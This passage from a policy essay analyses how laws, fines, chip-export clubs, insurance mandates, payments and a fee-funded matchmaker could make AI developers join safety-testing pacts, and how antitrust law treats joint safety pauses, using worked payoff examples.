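Anthropic promised evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, but the rest of the industry adopted a less demanding version. The Accord requires only that an independent auditor or evaluator check a company's controls. This fits the earlier calculation that pressure from a single leader is more likely to spread less burdensome practices. Amodei now argues that only a law can ensure wide compliance, so he doesn't expect example alone to be enough.

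The Accord's 31 December deadline for hiring an auditor may also change little at companies that had already arranged outside assessments. METR began its study inside Anthropic on 12 August, a month before Amodei's pledge, and OpenAI had named four outside assessors by November. Meta, xAI and Nvidia will be a better test of the Accord's effect, provided that they had no comparable outside audit before. If they appoint auditors with real access, the Accord will have achieved something that Anthropic's example alone did not.

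## Law, exclusion and payment as ways to make staying out cost more

In the six-firm example with competitive loss, joining a testing pact lowers a firm's payoff by 12, however many others have joined. Pressure from one leading company is unlikely to make up the difference, but a legal penalty, losing access to chips or customers, or a payment for joining might.

### What a legal duty changes

Suppose a law fines any firm that releases an untested model. Testing becomes the better choice once the fine, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, is more than 12. The fine must therefore exceed 24 if the authorities catch half of offenders, and 48 if they catch a quarter. When all six firms comply, each gets 8, because none loses customers to a rival that skips testing.

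Fines are also limited by what a firm can pay. A start-up with assets of 30 can lose no more than that, so to deter it the authorities would have to catch it more than 40% of the time, however large the fine. The power to block a release works better against such a firm, because it removes the sales that made skipping the test attractive.

American state laws require much less. California makes companies publish a safety framework, and New York soon will, but publishing one is much less of a burden than delaying a model, so these laws barely affect whether a company joins a testing pact. The EU AI Act goes further because it binds even companies that refuse the code of practice. In June 2026 Amodei called existing transparency laws insufficient and asked for mandatory tests and government power to block or reverse a release, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block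 dangerous AI* (2026).

In a November essay, Anthropic's CEO set out five principles for a law that would cover only companies at or near the frontier, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026).

| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| **Risk assessment** | An assessment before release, and also when a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally |
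| **Testing and auditing** | Tests by the government or by third parties it licenses, with power to block a model |
| **Embedded evaluators** | Access close to that of an employee |
| **Speed limit** | A wait of about 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to improve the next generation |
| **Pacing** | Safety standards that depend on capability, with power to stop a model that falls short |

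The speed limit shows why a company might want a law requiring something it could do alone. If a new frontier model comes out every six months, a wait of 60 to 90 days would cover 33% to 49% of the time between models, compared with about 8% for Anthropic's own 14-day wait. A company that accepted the longer wait alone could fall far behind, but it would keep its place if every rival had to wait too. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI still thinks the proposed waits are too short, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

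Congress may not pass anything like this soon. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton he expected the administration to veto any AI regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now cooperate.

### Developers the law doesn't reach

A national law doesn't bind every developer. The next table uses the six-firm example and assumes that firms outside the law don't test.

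| Firms the law binds | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Each bound firm gets** | 8 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| **Each other firm gets** | – | 20 | 16 | 12 |

If the law binds only three firms, they do worse than with no law, so they have good reason to lobby against it. The public may still gain, unless one untested model is enough to cause the disaster. Amodei thinks one may be enough, writing that a single company's defection could put the public at risk.

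He would slow Chinese competition by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, blocking remote use of data centres and protecting model weights from theft. He would also crack down on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Mowshowitz lists three bills on chips that he supports. These measures reduce the business a foreign developer can take from firms that do testing, but they don't make the foreign developer test anything.

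Exempting small firms spares a start-up with harmless models from tests it can't afford, but a small company may reach the frontier quickly by improving a model that somebody else has published. An exemption based on a model's capability would deal with that case better than one based on revenue or staff.

### Denying outsiders chips and customers

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a *climate club*, whose members would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on imports from non-members. The tariff would apply to all goods, so nobody would have to measure the carbon in each one. Nordhaus concluded that without penalties only agreements with small emission cuts were stable, while modest tariffs could hold together a large group that made deep cuts. A country would join if meeting the carbon price cost less than paying the tariffs. Each new member adds its own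 tariff, so the pressure on outsiders grows with membership, which is a necessary condition for a tipping point.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, part of a research institute that wants to halt work on superintelligence until it is safe, proposes a similar club of states for AI. Members would deny outsiders advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and ban imports of their AI services. The supply chain is narrow enough for this to work. American firms, mostly Nvidia, design the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to make them. The chips outsiders already have would also wear out.

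But the chip controls depend on the United States, China and their close allies all being members. The United States and China have the most to lose by stopping, and both would have to join before the club could put much pressure on anyone else.

Founders would also bear most of the cost of monitoring outsiders. Suppose there are ten states, and monitoring each outsider costs 1, split equally among members. Two members would pay 4 each, five would pay 1 each and eight would pay 0.25 each. The MIRI team therefore expects the large economies to finance the early monitoring.

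A threat of exclusion works only if members would carry it out. Suppose a chipmaker would earn 15 from selling to an outsider and lose 3 from the outsider's failure to test. It would rather sell, and if it refuses, a competing supplier may take the order. Governments can solve this by banning the sale, but they may back down when the ban hurts their own exporters. A tariff is easier to keep up because it brings in revenue.

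A member that competes with the outsider has another motive for refusing to supply it. Suppose a cloud company also builds AI models, and cutting off a rival developer would win it 14 in business. It would then gain 17 in total by refusing the sale, more than the 15 it would earn by selling. This makes its threat credible, but the company would carry it out mainly to weaken a competitor.

Exclusion can also fail after members impose it. The MIRI team's own examples are North Korea and Iran, and North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. Better algorithms may reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs. As a last resort, the team would allow members to sabotage, seize or disable equipment, which could start a war if the target were powerful.

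Governments could instead give contracts only to companies that test. A government loses little by doing this if several members sell similar models. In the six-firm example, though, the contracts would have to be worth more than 12 to each company, so the rule would have little effect on a firm that sells mainly to consumers.

### Insurance as a condition of doing business

If the law required AI developers to carry insurance, insurers could keep a company out of the market by refusing to cover its untested models, or they could charge it more. With the earlier figures of a 30% risk from an untested model and a loss of 50, a fair premium would be 15. A test that removed the risk would save the company 15, more than the 12 it loses by joining the pact. With a risk of 1%, the test would save only 0.5.

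However, insurance can make a company less careful because somebody else pays for the damage, a problem called *moral hazard*. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer does enough to offset this effect, for example by monitoring the company, leaving it with part of any loss or refusing a claim after gross negligence. He also cites cases in which insurers did the opposite, with some underpricing risk to win customers and others encouraging policyholders to hide information or tick boxes.

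He therefore wants a narrow mandate, limited to catastrophic risks that ordinary policies usually exclude. The mandate would encourage the major developers to form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, and would bar *pure captives*, insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself, since a captive puts no outsider's money at risk. A single mutual would have no competitors to undercut. But it would let established developers decide whether a newcomer could get insurance, so an outside authority would need to hear appeals.

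### Paying firms to join

A payment large enough to bring in a reluctant firm can also encourage others to hold out for one. The government can avoid this by offering every firm the same terms, but it would have to pay more than 72 in total to make joining worthwhile for each of the six firms, whatever the others do. If the threat of a fine makes every firm comply, the government spends money only on checking compliance.

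The MIRI team proposes paying members partly in kind, with access to the club's computers for beneficial uses and technical help for poorer countries. This suits countries that lack chips, but a company with its own data centres would gain little from it.

### A matchmaker that taxes cooperation

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a body that would fund safety research with fees on deals between AI companies. A Pigouvian tax charges people for the harm they cause to others.

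Kapelko starts from a 2025 model by Tan in which two firms race to deploy a powerful AI worth *V*. Deploying it costs *I*. The follower gets a share *S* of the value, and the AI is safe with probability *π*. If it isn't, both firms suffer damage *D*. Their payoffs are

Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The leader and the follower both bear the expected damage, so it doesn't affect the choice between leading and following. Leading is better once *V* is above *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)*π*], but its payoff is positive only when *V* is above [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*]/[(1 − *S*)*π*].

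With *I* = 10, *S* = 0.25, *D* = 100 and *π* = 0.8, the two thresholds are 25 and 50. At a value of 40, the leader gets −6 and the follower −12, so each firm rushes to deploy, although both would do better if neither deployed. The range between the thresholds is called the Suicide Region. In this example, it disappears if the probability of safety, *π*, rises to 0.95.

The matchmaker finances that improvement by charging a fee to pair companies that could gain from sharing computers, data or research. Suppose two companies are each worth 20 and sharing would raise both values by 10%, for a total gain of 4. Arranging the deal themselves would cost them 5, so they don't. The matchmaker arranges it for a total fee of 1, which it spends on safety research, and each company ends up 1.5 better off.

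Once two companies have met, they could make their next deal without the matchmaker and save the fee. The matchmaker would then exclude them from future deals. If each company expects one deal per period, the threat of exclusion deters cheating by any company that values a payoff next period at more than 25% of the same payoff today. But the punishment is weak if other companies keep dealing privately with the cheat, and each of them would gain by doing so. Kapelko expects public records and the small number of companies to prevent this.

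The weakest assumption is that the research makes AI safer without also making it more capable. Kapelko proves that if too much of the work speeds up capabilities, more deals can't make AI safe before the leader deploys it. In a stricter version, any such speedup eventually makes extra deals counterproductive. Kapelko would fund only projects whose results correlate weakly with general capability, but admits that no accepted test exists for some of the most important research.

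Even then, Kapelko argues, the matchmaker would do no worse than present safety funding, which isn't screened this way either. But the comparison leaves out the harm the fee is meant to cover, which is that deals to share computers and data speed up the companies.

A fee high enough to cover the expected damage may also drive the companies away. Kapelko's formula sets the fee at about 13 for the numbers above, with a year of safety research before deployment and values that grow by 50% a year. The deal brings the two companies only 4, so any fee they would accept covers less than a third of the expected damage.

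### What competition law may forbid

A matchmaker that pools the resources of leading developers would also have to satisfy competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal *per se*, without weighing their benefits. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, which compares benefits with harms. The next table draws mainly on *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026).

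| What the firms do together | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Share technical warnings about attacks | Low if they leave out commercial information |
| Test one another's models or write standards | Probably moderate, and higher for unreleased models |
| Pool computers or research | Probably moderate; a statute can limit the damages |
| Agree to delay or pause | High, because a court may see it as a cut in output |

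A firm that delays alone has made no agreement, so this part of the law doesn't apply. Conditional commitments protect a firm best from free-riders, but they are also the most likely to get it into legal trouble. Lawfare discusses Anthropic's June offer to pause if its rivals verifiably did too. If they accepted, the result would look much more like an agreement.

Legal uncertainty also raises the cost of joining. Suppose a pact brings a 10% chance of an antitrust lawsuit over harm worth 20. Successful plaintiffs can usually recover three times their loss, so the expected cost is 6, which raises a firm's loss from joining from 12 to 18. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits damages to the actual loss for qualifying joint research, which would cut the expected cost to 2, but the Act excludes agreements that restrict output.

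Felstead would amend that act to allow pauses linked to specific dangers, provided the pauses are transparent, temporary and open to review. He also suggests an exemption for sharing information about AI risks, modelled on a 2015 cybersecurity law. Competition agencies could act without Congress by replacing the collaboration guidelines they withdrew in December 2024. The Mercatus Center and CEI, two free-market research groups, have asked for new guidance that would protect joint safety work.

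European law has a similar structure. *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021) explains that Article 101(1) of the EU treaty prohibits anticompetitive agreements, but Article 101(3) exempts some of them. To qualify, an agreement must give consumers a fair share of its benefits and restrict competition no more than necessary.

### Whether firms need an exemption

In September, Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

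Several officials think existing antitrust law is enough. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver. He said OpenAI had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

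Their case is convincing for talks, shared warnings and probably joint tests, but weaker for joint delays. The 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity that Woodward alluded to covers technical information about threats, and Mondaq notes that it may not settle questions about the pace of development or the timing of releases. Kanter also argued that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products. That is true only of a company that would keep its customers if it were the only careful one.

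Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. Just Security objects that such reviews often take months, which is too long when collaboration is urgent. A pact meant to last for years could wait that long. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* adds that companies would also face risks over trade secrets, export controls and their duties to shareholders. A law that required every firm to wait 60 days would avoid the main antitrust problem, because the firms would be obeying a rule instead of making an agreement.

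### When a safety pact works like a cartel

The stability test for pacts came from the study of cartels, and a joint delay could raise profits much as a joint cut in output does. Developers would spend less on rushing out new models and could charge more for old ones. A testing rule can also keep out new competitors. A $10 million test takes 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year, but 20% for one that earns $50 million.

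Established firms might even support a mandatory test that does nothing for safety. Suppose the test costs each of them 10 but keeps out a new rival that can't afford it and would have taken business worth 12 from each. Each established firm then gains 2, so their willingness to pay for a test doesn't show that it improves safety.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, made this objection in September, saying "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for regulations that keep out challengers and for an antitrust exemption at the same time. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, said companies with shared commercial interests shouldn't write the rules under the protection of a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

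In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argued that Amodei's September proposals all favoured Anthropic, which was then winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf also expected companies to capture their embedded evaluators, because an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the company's staff will eventually apply for a job there. He accepted that banks have embedded supervisors, but said the arrangement works because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. Amodei's November plan would make evaluators compulsory, which answers part of this criticism but not the part about pay.

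Companies can also capture regulation by making it too weak. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI said the only federal bill Anthropic had supported was an industry draft from October. The draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposed framework described the override of state laws in far more detail than the tests, danger thresholds or assessors. These examples suggest that the companies want one lenient rule more than a barrier against newcomers.

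Unlike that draft, Amodei's plan would leave states free to go further in most areas, and a company that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. The plan would also exempt small developers far from the frontier. Its costs would still fall on a newcomer just as it began to threaten the leaders' position, but by then its models could be as dangerous as theirs.

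An honest pact would need the same combination that alarms Ferguson, which is legal permission for members to slow down together and a rule that stops outsiders from taking their customers while they do. A cartel would ask for the same two things, so the request is weak evidence of motive. Bullock proposes a better test, which is to write the strong bill that Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

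### Terms that would be useless to a cartel

The terms of a pact can limit its members' commercial gains from it. Some of the terms below come from Felstead's proposals and Mondaq's advice to companies, and the rest follow from the objections.

| Term | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Any developer can join on the same terms | Members shutting out a rival |
| Duties depend on a model's capability | Rules aimed at newcomers or small firms |
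| An outside authority starts and ends each delay | Members timing delays to suit their sales |
| Each delay names a danger and has an end date | A permanent cut in output |
| Members share warnings and test methods, but not prices, customers or product plans | Collusion in the market |
| Public funds help small developers pay for tests | Costs that only large firms can bear |

The fifth term seems to conflict with enforcement, because members need to know something about a rival's plans to tell whether it has kept to a delay. Outside evaluators can resolve this by reporting only whether each company has complied.

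Another possible option is a professional body. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* suggests that such a body for AI could forbid its members to build unsafe systems, much as medical and legal associations set ethical standards. Courts might then apply the rule of reason, provided that the standards corrected a market failure and didn't directly affect price or output. The paper presents this only as a plausible argument. A rule that delayed every new AI model would have trouble meeting the condition on output.

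Exclusion needs the most care because members can use a safety pact to ruin a competitor if they decide who gets chips, cloud services or insurance. A public authority that has no product to sell and can hear the outsider's side is better placed to decide, though it will need enough expertise to judge the companies' evidence.
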